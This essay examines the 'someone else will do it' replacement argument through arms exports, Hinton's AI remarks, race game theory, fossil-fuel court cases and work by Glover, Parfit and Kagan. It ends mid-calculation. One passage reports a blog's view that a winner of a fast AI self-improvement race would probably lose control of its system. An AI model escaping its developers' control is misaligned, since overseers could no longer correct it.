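# "If I don't do it, someone else will": replaceability, collective action and arms races

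## What "someone else will do it" claims

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is a common defence of taking part in something harmful. It relies on the replacement claim, a prediction that if one agent abstains, another will do the same thing instead. The replacement excuse uses this claim to deny blame for taking part. The economists Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, call the reasoning "replacement logic", a phrase they take from their colleague Joel Sobel, and they find it in bribery, corporate fraud, firing squads and the testimony of doctors who selected prisoners at Auschwitz. The reasoning matters beyond individual conscience because many people can use it at once. Each may be right that abstaining alone would achieve nothing, yet together they may bring about a result that none of them wanted.

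Governments often reason this way about arms exports. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then British prime minister, said that Britain could close down its defence industry if it wanted to, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' undated web essay *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes the remark and credits The Mirror.

Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, went further on 26 October 2016, when the House of Commons debated an opposition motion to suspend British support for the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen until it was clear whether the coalition had broken the laws of war. Johnson treated the motion as a call to stop selling arms and warned that Britain would be "vacating a space", according to Hansard (2016), the official record of Parliament. He said other western countries would rapidly fill it, selling "with nothing like the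 same compunctions, criteria or respect for humanitarian law". More importantly, he added, Britain would lose its moderating influence on the war. Crispin Blunt, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, made a more technical argument that if the Saudis had to turn elsewhere, they would not get laser-guided bombs or British advice on how to run their operations. Tasmina Ahmed-Sheikh of the Scottish National Party argued that because Britain trained Saudi pilots and sold both the bombs and the planes that dropped them, it had "a material stake in this disastrous conflict" and a corresponding responsibility. The motion failed by 283 votes to 193, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Opposition Motion* (2016).

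Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, applied the thought to his own career when he left Google in May 2023. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he told the New York Times he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), a Spectator interview from the day the news broke, Hinton said he did not really regret his life's work. He mentioned "the standard excuse" again, then added that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, and the risks distant and uncertain. This second reason would hold even if nobody else had been working in the field. Hinton also made a replacement claim about states. He saw no chance of a pause in AI development, because if the West paused, China would not.

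### The argument in premises

None of these speakers set the reasoning out in full. Written as steps, it runs:

1. If I abstain, another will act in my place.
2. The outcome will then be no better than if I had acted.
3. Only the difference that my choice makes to the outcome counts in judging that choice.
4. So my taking part is not wrong.

Premise (1), the replacement claim, does not by itself establish premise (2). A substitute may arrive later, charge more, supply less or do worse work. Blunt assumed that other sellers would offer the Saudis different weapons from the British ones. He thought this counted in favour of British sales, since a less accurate bomb may kill more civilians. But an air force with poorer weapons and no British advice may also fly fewer missions, which would count against British sales.

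Premise (2) is about the counterfactual difference an agent makes, which is the outcome if it acts minus the outcome if it abstains, given how others would respond. Suppose a country is about to sell 100 missiles to a government at war. If a rival would supply 100 missiles in its place, the counterfactual difference of the sale is zero missiles. If the rival could supply only 70, the difference is 30. An agent is "pivotal" if its choice alone changes whether an outcome occurs. The seller is not pivotal to whether the buyer gets missiles in either case, because the rival would supply some anyway. An agent can therefore make a harm larger even if it is right that it could not have prevented it.

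Premise (3) is a moral principle, so evidence about markets or rivals can't establish it. It comes from consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge whether an act is right solely by its results. The best-known is utilitarianism, which measures results by welfare. Taliaferro (2017), a philosopher answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, imagines two people applying for a job in which one of them will unfairly injure somebody, and nothing can prevent the injury. He writes that for a utilitarian, it may be an open question which of them should do it. But if the one who gets the job has a weak character and is more likely to go on to commit further injustices, a utilitarian would count that too, and it could settle the question. Followers of Kant and of virtue ethics usually hold that who does the harm matters a great deal, whatever the overall results. Taliaferro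 points to Bernard Williams, who made the classic case against utilitarianism from the value of integrity.

The essay at Butterflies and Wheels makes the bolder objection that even consequentialism cannot support the argument, because an action with bad consequences is wrong whatever others would have done. This is an unusual reading of the theory. Consequentialists normally compare an act with the agent's alternatives, so a harm that would have happened anyway does not count against the act. The essay makes a stronger, separate point that people answer for their own contribution to a result as well as for the net result. In its example, three young men come across an old man walking alone, and two of them cannot talk the third out of robbing him. If one of the two then robs the old man instead, hardly anyone would call him blameless, although the old man would have lost his money either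 way. Ahmed-Sheikh's speech on Yemen rested on the same idea. So, in a way, does the export rule that Johnson described to the House. Its most relevant test is whether there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the weapons in serious violations of humanitarian law, and as he stated it, the test has no exception for a buyer who could get them elsewhere.

### Three conclusions

People draw different conclusions from these premises, sometimes several at once. The mildest is "I am not to blame". Criminal lawyers distinguish an excuse from a justification. A defendant with an excuse did something wrong but does not deserve blame for it, perhaps because he acted under duress or on a false belief. A defendant with a justification did nothing wrong. Hinton used the word "excuse", and offered it only as a consolation. Andrew Fastow, who as chief financial officer helped to hide the energy company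 Enron's losses before its collapse in 2001, did not allow himself even an excuse. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had objected, "but that doesn't excuse it". It is consistent to believe, as Fastow did, that someone else would have done the same thing and that this is no excuse.

The stronger conclusion, stated in step (4), is "I am permitted to take part". This is the natural reading of Blair's remark, and it is a justification in the lawyers' sense. But if the outcome is exactly the same whether or not an agent acts, and only the outcome counts, then abstaining is also permitted, and the premises give no reason to prefer either. Something else has to decide between them, usually the salary, the contract or the export revenue. The essay at Butterflies and Wheels similarly observes that people mostly use this argument when they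 have something to gain by acting or something to lose by holding back.

Johnson concluded that Britain *ought* to go on selling, and premise (2) is too weak to support that. He needed the outcome to be worse if Britain withdrew, so he had to predict how the substitute would behave as well as that there would be one. Falk and colleagues call his version a refinement of the ordinary argument, and they caution that the supposed good side effects of taking part may often be mere excuses. The case for taking part because others are worse has its own evidence and weaknesses. It is a different argument from Blair's, and a speaker who switches from one to the other under questioning is no longer defending the original argument.

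### Two claims that sound similar

"Someone else will do it" claims that if one participant drops out, others will make up the difference. It is easily confused with "others are doing it too", which doesn't imply that anyone would do more. Suppose ten countries each sell 100 missiles for use in the same war. If one stops and the other nine make up the shortfall, the total stays at 1,000. If the nine carry on as before, the total falls to 900. Each country's sales then add to the harm, and the one that stopped has made a difference of 100 missiles, however many others are still selling.

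Falk and colleagues give both bribery and doping in sport as settings for replacement logic, but by this test they differ. A citizen who wants an illegal permit needs only one official who will take a bribe, so if one refuses, the citizen tries the next and still gets the permit. When a cyclist stays clean, nobody else starts doping to replace him, so there is one fewer doper, even though a doped rival may win the race instead and leave him with a real grievance.

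"Someone else will help" is the other closely related claim, and people use it to excuse doing nothing. Psychologists study this as the bystander effect, typically by staging an emergency, such as an injury to the experimenter, and seeing whether anybody steps in. Falk and colleagues explain how this differs from the replacement they study. A bystander who decides to help knows that the victim will get help, because one helper is enough. With replacement, one willing person is enough to cause the harm, so someone who refuses to take part cannot be sure of having saved anybody. Refusing is therefore less certain to do good than helping is, and this is a large part of the appeal of "someone else will do it".

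### The prisoner's dilemma

So far we have treated the other participants' actions as something to predict, but they are making predictions too. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its most famous example, the prisoner's dilemma, shows how reasoning that is sound for each side can leave both worse off. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom gains by informing on the other. Here the two sides are competitors developing a dangerous technology, and each can either race (develop it at full speed) or restrain itself. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell belongs to side A.

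| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what B chooses. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is A's best response in both cases. A dominant strategy is one that serves an agent best whatever the others choose, so racing is dominant for A. The table is symmetrical, so racing is also dominant for B. Both therefore race, and each gets 1.

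That result is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If one side alone stopped racing, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. If both sides held back, each would get 3, but that is not an equilibrium because either side could get 4 by racing while the other held back.

The result is poor because neither side bears all the harm its choice causes. If A switches from restraint to racing, A always gains one point and B always loses three (from 3 to 0 if B restrains itself, from 4 to 1 if B races). Those three points are an external cost, meaning harm that falls on people other than the one who acts. When both sides race, each gains one point from its own choice and loses three from the other's, so each falls from 3 to 1. The table covers only the two competitors, so any harm to the public would be additional.

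A competitor in this position can truthfully say that its rival will race whether or not it does. But premise (2), that the outcome is no better if one abstains, now holds only from the abstainer's point of view. If A holds back while B races, A gets 0 instead of 1, and B gets 4 instead of 1. Provided that a point is worth the same to both, their combined total is 4 if A holds back and 2 if it races. So "someone else will" means something different here than it did when Blair said it. Blair was predicting that the same weapons would reach the same buyers, while a racer in a prisoner's dilemma is predicting that restraint would leave it worse off, and it adds harm of its own by joining in.

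Not every race has these payoffs. Hinton told Lazarus that Google had chatbots for quite a long time and responsibly held them back, and that it could do so because it was in the lead. Once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, he said, "There was no choice." On this account, releasing chatbots became Google's best option only after a rival had moved, so it was not a dominant strategy.

Whether premise (2) holds can therefore depend on which game the competitors are in, because in some games restraint by one side makes restraint the better choice for the other. Researchers who model AI races mathematically test the same premise when they work out how the danger changes with the number of competitors and the distance between them. The claim that a worse developer would fill the gap requires a stronger version of premise (2), so it requires evidence about how the supposedly better developers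 behave once they are in the race.

Premise (3) is harder to defend when a harm has more contributors than it needs, because no single person's choice changes anything and yet the harm is plainly somebody's doing. The premise is also harder to apply when competitors think alike. One side's choice may then be evidence of what the other will choose, so it is unclear what "the difference that my choice makes" should include. Laboratory experiments can show how far people act on premise (3) when they believe they are replaceable, but not whether it is true.

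Premise (1) is the easiest to test with ordinary evidence. Labour markets and the history of weapons programmes show how often a substitute was really available, and intelligence records show how often governments misjudged their rivals. It is also the only premise that the participants can make false themselves, by each promising to hold back if the others do.

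## Whether someone else really would

How much good it does to abstain depends partly on how likely someone else is to step in. People usually treat the claim that someone else would as either true or false, but a substitute may be likely without being certain.

Let M be the harm an agent would do by acting. If the agent abstains, a substitute steps in with probability q and does harm S, so abstaining avoids M − qS of harm on average. Take the sale of 100 missiles again, with a rival that could supply the same number. If the chance that it does so is 80 per cent, refusing keeps 20 missiles out of the war on average. In practice, refusing keeps out either all 100 or none, and the seller can't know which beforehand. So premise (2), that the outcome is no better if one abstains, can be false even when a substitute is very likely.

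Abstaining stops helping only when the substitute's harm (S) is at least 1/q times one's own (M), where q is the probability that the substitute steps in. At q = 0.8 the substitute must be 1.25 times as harmful, and at q = 0.5 twice as harmful. Boris Johnson told the Commons that other countries would sell to the Saudis with fewer scruples than Britain. If he was 80 per cent sure that they would step in, his argument required them to do over 25 per cent more harm than Britain, which is a more specific claim than that they were worse.

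The same calculation applies to benefits. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) imagines a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week and whose replacement would save nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. He takes the replacement as certain because many people compete for such jobs. If there were only an even chance of finding a replacement, she would make a difference of 5.5 lives a week (10 − 4.5).

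S is also easy to overstate, because the substitute would otherwise have been doing something else. If the rival arms maker has a limited stock and diverts missiles from a second war, S is only the difference between the harm the missiles do in this war and the harm they would have done in the second.

### Replacement in a market

When one producer of a commodity such as oil or coal withdraws some supply, the price goes up a little and many other producers each sell slightly more, often without any particular rival deciding to step in. But the higher price also leads buyers to use less, so the other producers replace only part of the withdrawn supply.

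Economists measure these responses as elasticities. The supply elasticity, Es, is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity, Ed, is the percentage change in purchases for the same price rise, and is negative because buyers purchase less. Suppose that the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day, that Es is 0.6 and Ed is −0.3, and that one producer withdraws 0.9 million barrels a day. A price rise of 1 per cent brings 0.6 million extra barrels from other producers and cuts purchases by 0.3 million. Together these equal the amount withdrawn, so the price settles 1 per cent higher. Other producers replace two thirds of the withdrawn oil, and world consumption falls by the remaining third.

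In general, if the price rises by x per cent, other producers add Es·x and buyers give up |Ed|·x, both as percentages of the market. The two must add up to the amount withdrawn, so the share replaced is Es·x/(Es·x + |Ed|·x). The x cancels, which leaves:

share replaced = Es/(Es + |Ed|)

If a withdrawal is too small to change the elasticities, the share of the withdrawn barrels that other producers replace does not depend on the size of the producer that withdraws them. Other producers replace all of the barrels only if buyers ignore the price altogether, or if those producers can expand without limit at the current price.

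The US Bureau of Land Management approved leases to expand coal mines on the assumption that, without them, the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere and national emissions would be no lower. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that this "perfect substitution assumption" was arbitrary. The agency had pointed to nothing that showed other mines could easily fill the gap at a comparable price, according to the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019), which relied on the ruling in an Australian case. The American judges also called the assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand, according to *Gloucester Resources case*, an undated web page on the Australian litigation.

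Published estimates for fossil fuels vary widely but fall well short of complete replacement. In a lawsuit against Shell, the climate scientists Erickson and Green cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing new licences for fossil fuel extraction. According to the Hague Court of Appeal's summary of their evidence (2024), worldwide consumption would fall by between 0.2 and 0.6 units for every unit of American production withheld, so other producers would replace between 40 and 80 per cent of it. If the demand elasticity is −0.3, those shares correspond to supply elasticities of 0.2 and 1.2 respectively. The figures are only a rough guide to what would happen if a single company cut back, because they concern a whole country's production and reached the court through one party's experts.

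The harm, however, depends on how much the fuel emits as well as on its quantity. If other producers replace two thirds of the withdrawn fuel, withdrawal still lowers emissions unless the replacement emits at least 1.5 times as much per unit. The replacement can emit that much when customers switch to a different fuel. The Hague judges gave the example of Shell selling gas to a company that used to burn coal, which raises the emissions from Shell's own products but may lower the world's total. Withdrawing that gas could lead the customer to burn coal again.

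### Many possible substitutes

Some harms need just one willing person. If a scientist keeps a dangerous discovery secret, it becomes public as soon as any other scientist who has made it decides to publish. Suppose that there are N others, that each would publish with probability p, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

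q = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five rivals each have an independent 0.3 chance of acting, the probability q that at least one of them acts is 0.83, even though each will probably hold back. With ten rivals, q is 0.97.

But rivals rarely decide entirely independently. They may read the same evidence of danger or answer to the same regulator, and so tend to act together or hold back together. If their choices are perfectly correlated, q is 0.3 however many of them there are. Abstaining then avoids 70 per cent of the expected harm, against 17 per cent when the five decide independently. Real cases lie somewhere in between. Anyone who cites a long list of competitors to show that a harm is inevitable therefore also has to show that they decide independently.

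Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive the same formula for people who are well-meaning and unbiased. In their model, each of N agents can take an initiative that would affect everybody. Its true value to the common good is V*, which nobody knows. Each agent estimates V* with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When V* is negative, going ahead is a mistake, and it takes only one agent to make it. If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about half, and with five it is 58 per cent. The most optimistic estimate decides for everybody, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the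 goods are worth. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

The curse helps explain why the replacement claim is so often true when many people can act. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, to release a dozen or two in 1859. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction. He at first resolved to tell nobody, but he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments.

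Yet the curse also gives people who believe the claim a reason to distrust their own judgement. If many others could have acted and none has, an agent who is about to act is probably the most optimistic of the group, and has probably overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose that agents act only if their estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. In a version of the model where true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Letting only the tallest agent decide is a cruder rule, but it also removes the group's bias towards acting, because height is unrelated to optimism. A majority vote removes the bias too, and also guards against a single bad judge. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until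 they could agree on safety rules. They reached agreement at the Asilomar conference the following February. Such a pause lowers q, because each laboratory that joins is one fewer possible substitute.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an awkward objection to their own proposal. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of America's war in Vietnam, and most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. A rule of deferring to the group would apparently have stopped him, along with many of the mavericks behind scientific progress. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may simply remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. An undated reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes the passage as a concession that history does not support their rule. They do accept that people may have deferred too much to authority in the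 past, in which case the curse would have partly corrected the problem, but they argue that this is less likely in modern science, which rewards originality. Their calculation also assumes that agents make errors independently. If everyone shares the same mistaken estimate, adding more agents doesn't raise the chance of a mistake.

### Replacement that comes late

A substitute who is certain to come may still take time to arrive. If a harm continues at a steady h a year and the substitute starts t years late, abstaining avoids h × t by the time the substitute begins. In some businesses t is very short. Richard Druce, an economist whose reports Shell submitted to the Hague court, studied the 2001 bankruptcy of the energy trader Enron. He found that its effects on the spot market for oil, where buyers pay for immediate delivery, lasted only a few months, and inferred that other traders had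 taken over Enron's business in that time.

Whether a delay permanently reduces the harm depends on what people do with the time. The mine in the Australian case, at Rocky Hill in New South Wales, would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, or about 1.3 million tonnes a year. Suppose a substitute mine opened two years later and also ran for 16 years. The world would burn the same amount of coal, only later. But if governments ended the use of coal two years before the substitute was due to close, its remaining output, about 2.6 million tonnes, would stay in the ground.

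Late replacement is a natural assumption about AI, because several developers are working towards similar systems. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay written before GPT-5 was released, points out that electricity, cars and computers reached every developed country, whoever invented them first. It argues that a developer two years behind in AI has a slightly worse AI. Nuclear weapons were different, since a country either had them or did not. The essay answers people who oppose delaying AI because China might win the race, by arguing that coming second does little harm when followers can catch up. But if followers can catch up, a leading company can also achieve less by stopping. Others would probably reach the same capabilities before long, so stopping would only delay them.

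The delay from a leader stopping is harder to estimate than it looks, because the gap between the leader and its followers measures how quickly they catch up while the leader is still moving and they can learn from it or, as the essay mentions, steal its technology. A follower that trails by a year might need two or three if it had to find its own way. But if the nearest rival does its own research and is three months behind, the leader would delay matters by perhaps three months, however far behind everybody else was. Estimating t therefore requires identifying the next developer able to get there independently.

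Astral Codex Ten makes one exception. If an AI system could improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months became overwhelming, a later developer might not be able to take the leader's place, and it would matter greatly who came first. The essay calls this unlikely and adds that even then the winner would probably lose control of its own system.

### Newcomers who displace nobody

In the cases so far, the substitute acts only if the agent abstains, as when only one supplier can win a contract. But a new AI company can open without an existing one closing, and the existing ones may well carry on at the same pace whether or not it opens.

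To allow for this, let q₀ be the probability that a rival acts if the agent abstains, and q₁ the probability that it acts if the agent acts too. The expected harm is M + q₁S if the agent acts and q₀S if it abstains. Abstaining therefore avoids:

M − (q₀ − q₁)S

Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as replacement. In the contract case q₁ is zero, which gives the original M − qS. If a rival has a 90 per cent chance of building a dangerous system whether or not the agent does, the difference is zero, and an agent that stays out avoids all of M. Here M must mean the harm the agent *adds* to what the rival does. A second disclosure of the same secret may add almost no harm, while a second fleet of missiles probably adds a lot.

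One agent's entry can also make others more likely to act. For example, Geoffrey Hinton says Google held its chatbots back until a competitor acted. Suppose a rival acts with probability 0.5 if the agent abstains and 0.9 if the agent goes ahead, and each would do one unit of harm. Abstaining then avoids 1.4 units of expected harm, the agent's own unit plus 0.4 from the rival. An agent who goes ahead on the grounds that others will do it anyway makes that prediction more likely to come true.

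Even the number of jobs at a company isn't entirely fixed, although MacAskill assumes that a petrochemical company whose chosen engineer turned it down would hire another. If enough engineers refused such work, the company would have to pay more and might hire fewer of them, so the elasticity formula applies to labour as it does to oil.

### Fossil fuel companies in court

Companies have made the replacement claim in several climate cases, and judges have had to decide whether the evidence supported it. In the Rocky Hill case, the developer, Gloucester Resources, appealed against the refusal of permission for its mine, which was for coking coal, used to make steel. The company's expert, Dr Fisher, said that if Australian mines did not meet demand, investment would go to mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He said emissions would then be at least as high, and perhaps higher, because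 Australian mines worked to stricter standards. In the terms used above, he was claiming that q was close to 1 and S was at least as large as M.

Brian Preston, the chief judge, rejected this in February 2019. He found no certainty that India or Indonesia would open new mines. India had already imposed a tax on coal, and developing countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse mines of their own. The company had produced no evidence on how price and demand would affect substitution. He answered the claim that mining would move to countries with lower standards by relying on two experts, who agreed that other Australian mines, existing or approved, could meet the likely demand for coking coal. This was a good answer to the point about standards, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his reasoning, because if other Australian mines could supply the coal, much of it might be burned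 anyway, without any new mine abroad.

Preston also based his decision on a "logical flaw" he saw in the argument. He reasoned that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because another mine might cause it too. This is an objection to premise (3), the principle that only the difference one makes counts, and it would apply even if replacement were certain.

People sometimes read too much into the ruling. Preston refused the mine chiefly for its planning, visual and social effects, and wrote that these were enough by themselves. *Gloucester Resources case* shows that Australian authorities and courts had accepted versions of the market substitution argument in several earlier cases, from 2005 onwards. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the court ignored those cases. The company announced in May 2019 that it would not appeal. In September the state's planning commission rejected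 the same argument when it refused another large mine, at Bylong.

Dutch courts have disagreed on this question. In 2021, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions to 45 per cent below 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order covered emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel. Shell objected that other suppliers would sell the fuel in its place. The district court answered that any reduction helps to combat climate change, and it assumed that limiting production would reduce emissions.

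The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024, mainly because climate science gave no agreed reduction percentage for a particular company. But the court also accepted much of Shell's replacement claim. About two thirds of the emissions in question came from oil and gas that Shell bought from other producers and resold. Shell could comply by reselling less, and the fuel would reach the same customers through another trader. Druce's study of Enron supported this. Milieudefensie replied that Shell's trading arm was much harder to replace than Enron because it owned tankers and storage and financed independent producers. The judges were not persuaded, since Shell could sell less fuel of its own and still offer those services to whoever took its place.

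The judges did not extend this reasoning to oil and gas that Shell extracts itself. They wrote that other companies make up for a limit on production less easily than for a limit on sales. They thought it plausible that meeting the world's climate goals would require limits on supply, and said that Shell's planned investment in new fields "may be at odds" with its duty of care, though they did not have to decide the point. They also held that Shell had its own responsibility to reduce emissions, even though the replacement claim defeated this particular order.

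The Australian and Dutch judgments differ partly because different sides had to prove their case. The lack of evidence about substitution counted against Gloucester Resources, which wanted permission for a mine. A similar gap counted against Milieudefensie, which wanted an order against Shell and had to show under Dutch law that the order would make a relevant difference. Preston also thought that other countries might follow Australia's example, which would lower q, whereas the Hague court thought it too speculative that an order would send a signal to other investors. Neither court had figures for how likely others were to follow.

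Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026), a post on Donovan's website about Shell, described the case as still pending on 13 October. According to Milieudefensie's account in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*, Shell has repeated to the court that oil and gas would reach the market through other companies. Milieudefensie replies that Shell contradicts itself, because it also warns that forcing it to cut emissions would gravely endanger energy security. The two claims do conflict in their strongest forms, since customers would have as much energy as before if other suppliers fully and promptly replaced Shell's fuel. If they could not, some of the emissions would be avoided.

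On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled against another oil company, TotalEnergies, deciding that it must account for the emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). Milieudefensie says that the judges also rejected the company's argument that an obligation to act on these emissions would be ineffective. The group has also begun a second case against Shell (Duurzaam Ondernemen, *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*). This time it is asking for an end to drilling in new oil and gas fields, so Shell could not comply merely by leaving resale to another trader.

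## Harms that no single participant changes

Suppose a substitute is certain to step in at once and do exactly the same harm. In the formula for replacement, q is then 1 and S equals M, so abstaining prevents no harm. Premises (1) and (2) are true, and the case for taking part depends on premise (3), that a choice should be judged only by the difference it makes.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of case in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish version, Glover 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover writes that if this is a good defence, it is hard to find a wrong it would not excuse, because somebody will always take a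 job as a hired killer or a police torturer. But he thinks the defence is very hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the obvious reply, "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But a full description of what this scientist does is "taking the job when someone equally qualified would take it if he refused", and if everyone in that position did the same, the result would be no worse than if they had all been replaced. If the description leaves out other people's behaviour, acting on the question can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because it would be good if all countries did, and be destroyed because it was the only one that did.

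Glover finds side effects more promising. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, and if he took the weapons job instead, the applicants he displaced might not do that research. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. He might plan to take the job and work as slowly as he can without being sacked, but Glover warns that a habit of deceit is hard to confine to one part of a life. These are all objections to premise (2), since they show that the two outcomes differ. They are often good, but Glover concedes that they don't cover every case. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work might do no good by refusing.

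### Two shooters

Derek Parfit used a simpler example in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. His death is an overdetermined harm, meaning one that would still occur if any one contributor abstained. Given that the other fires, neither X nor Y makes a difference to whether the man dies. Anyone who accepts premise (3) seems forced to say that neither did wrong, which Parfit thought absurd.

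Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If X and Y had both held their fire, the man they shot would have lived. But he would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, so Parfit had to specify who belongs to the group. He chose the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which excludes Astaire.

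The rule also distinguishes two similar cases. In both, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In the first, Y wants the victim dead. The victim would have lived only if both X and Y had acted differently, so both are in the group and both act wrongly. In the second, Y acts only because the victim is already dying and killing him is the only way to save another person's life. If X had not used the poison, Y would not have killed anyone, so the group is X alone, and Y does what he ought to do.

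Parfit's principle fits the two shooters better than it fits Glover's scientist. Both shooters fire, but the scientist's substitute never does the work, because the scientist has the job. To condemn the scientist as a member of a group, we would have to include the unsuccessful applicants in it, who only showed that they were willing to do the work.

Parfit soon gave up the principle. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough. He distinguished what a person ought to do given all the facts from what he ought to do given what he has reason to believe. Only the second matters for blame. If each shooter fires without knowing about the other, each has every reason to think that he is killing someone, and it would not be unjust to punish both as murderers. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each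 made the other more likely to shoot, so each made a difference by agreeing.

This leaves shooters who have made no agreement but expect each other to fire, as in a firing squad. Parfit argued that each should hold his fire if there is the slightest chance that the others will too, since this cannot make the outcome worse and might save a life. But if holding back has a downside, a person who does so alone makes things slightly worse, and the case becomes one of the coordination problems that Donald Regan studied. When there is no chance that the others will hold their fire, Parfit could only point to the shooters' motives, which he said may deserve blame depending on the details. Firing squads often make individual responsibility even harder to trace. As Falk and colleagues describe, members may be randomly given a gun loaded with a blank, so none of them can be sure of having fired a real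 bullet.

### Harms too small to notice

People also say "it makes no difference" about contributions that make a tiny difference. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral scruples, and each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager for that villager to notice. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

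Glover's answer is the principle of divisibility. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm rather than as zero. If a hundred such acts together make a noticeable difference, each causes a hundredth of it. By this principle, each bandit did as much harm as the week before, because he again took a hundred beans in all, the equivalent of one lunch.

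The principle of divisibility applies only where every contribution adds something. In an election with two candidates, a candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. Glover calls such a sharp boundary an absolute threshold, and a vote that doesn't carry the total up to or across it has no effect on who wins. The shooting victim is likewise either dead or alive, so the principle gives no grounds for condemning the two shooters.

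Parfit's best-known example of tiny effects is the Harmless Torturers, which involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer used to turn up the current on one victim a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns it up once on all thousand victims. In the New Statesman's telling, the victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made anybody's pain perceptibly worse. In the book, Parfit was prepared to condemn the torturers for what they do together. In the 1988 draft, he preferred to say that each does as much harm as before, spread over more people.

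Parfit supported this with a story about a torturer's nephew who visits and presses the button for fun. The machines are already half primed, and his uncle tells him that lightning did this. The nephew is acting alone if that is true, but he is one of a group if other torturers primed the machines. The victims feel the same either way, and Parfit thought the objection to pressing the button was the same too.

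The draft also includes an example that distinguishes a tiny effect from no effect. Many people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will take it to wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only a drop, but the drops add up, so everyone has a reason to contribute. Once the cart is full, an extra pint only makes a pint overflow, so there is no reason to add it. A polluter who calls his fumes a drop in the ocean is still adding to the pollution, whereas Glover's scientist is more like someone who arrives when the cart is already full.

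### Kagan's threshold reply

Many everyday cases seem to lie between the two. If one customer stops buying chicken, a shop may not order any fewer, but it will if enough customers stop. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, uses the term "inefficacy argument" for the argument that an individual therefore has no reason to abstain, or at least none connected with the outcome. This argument is particularly awkward for consequentialists, who hold that only results matter. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, points out that these acts seem wrong precisely because of their results, yet consequentialism apparently cannot condemn any of them.

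Kagan's solution is to consider the chance of making a difference. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Twenty-four purchases in every 25 then have no effect on his orders, and the other one triggers an order for 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering it. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore:

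1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

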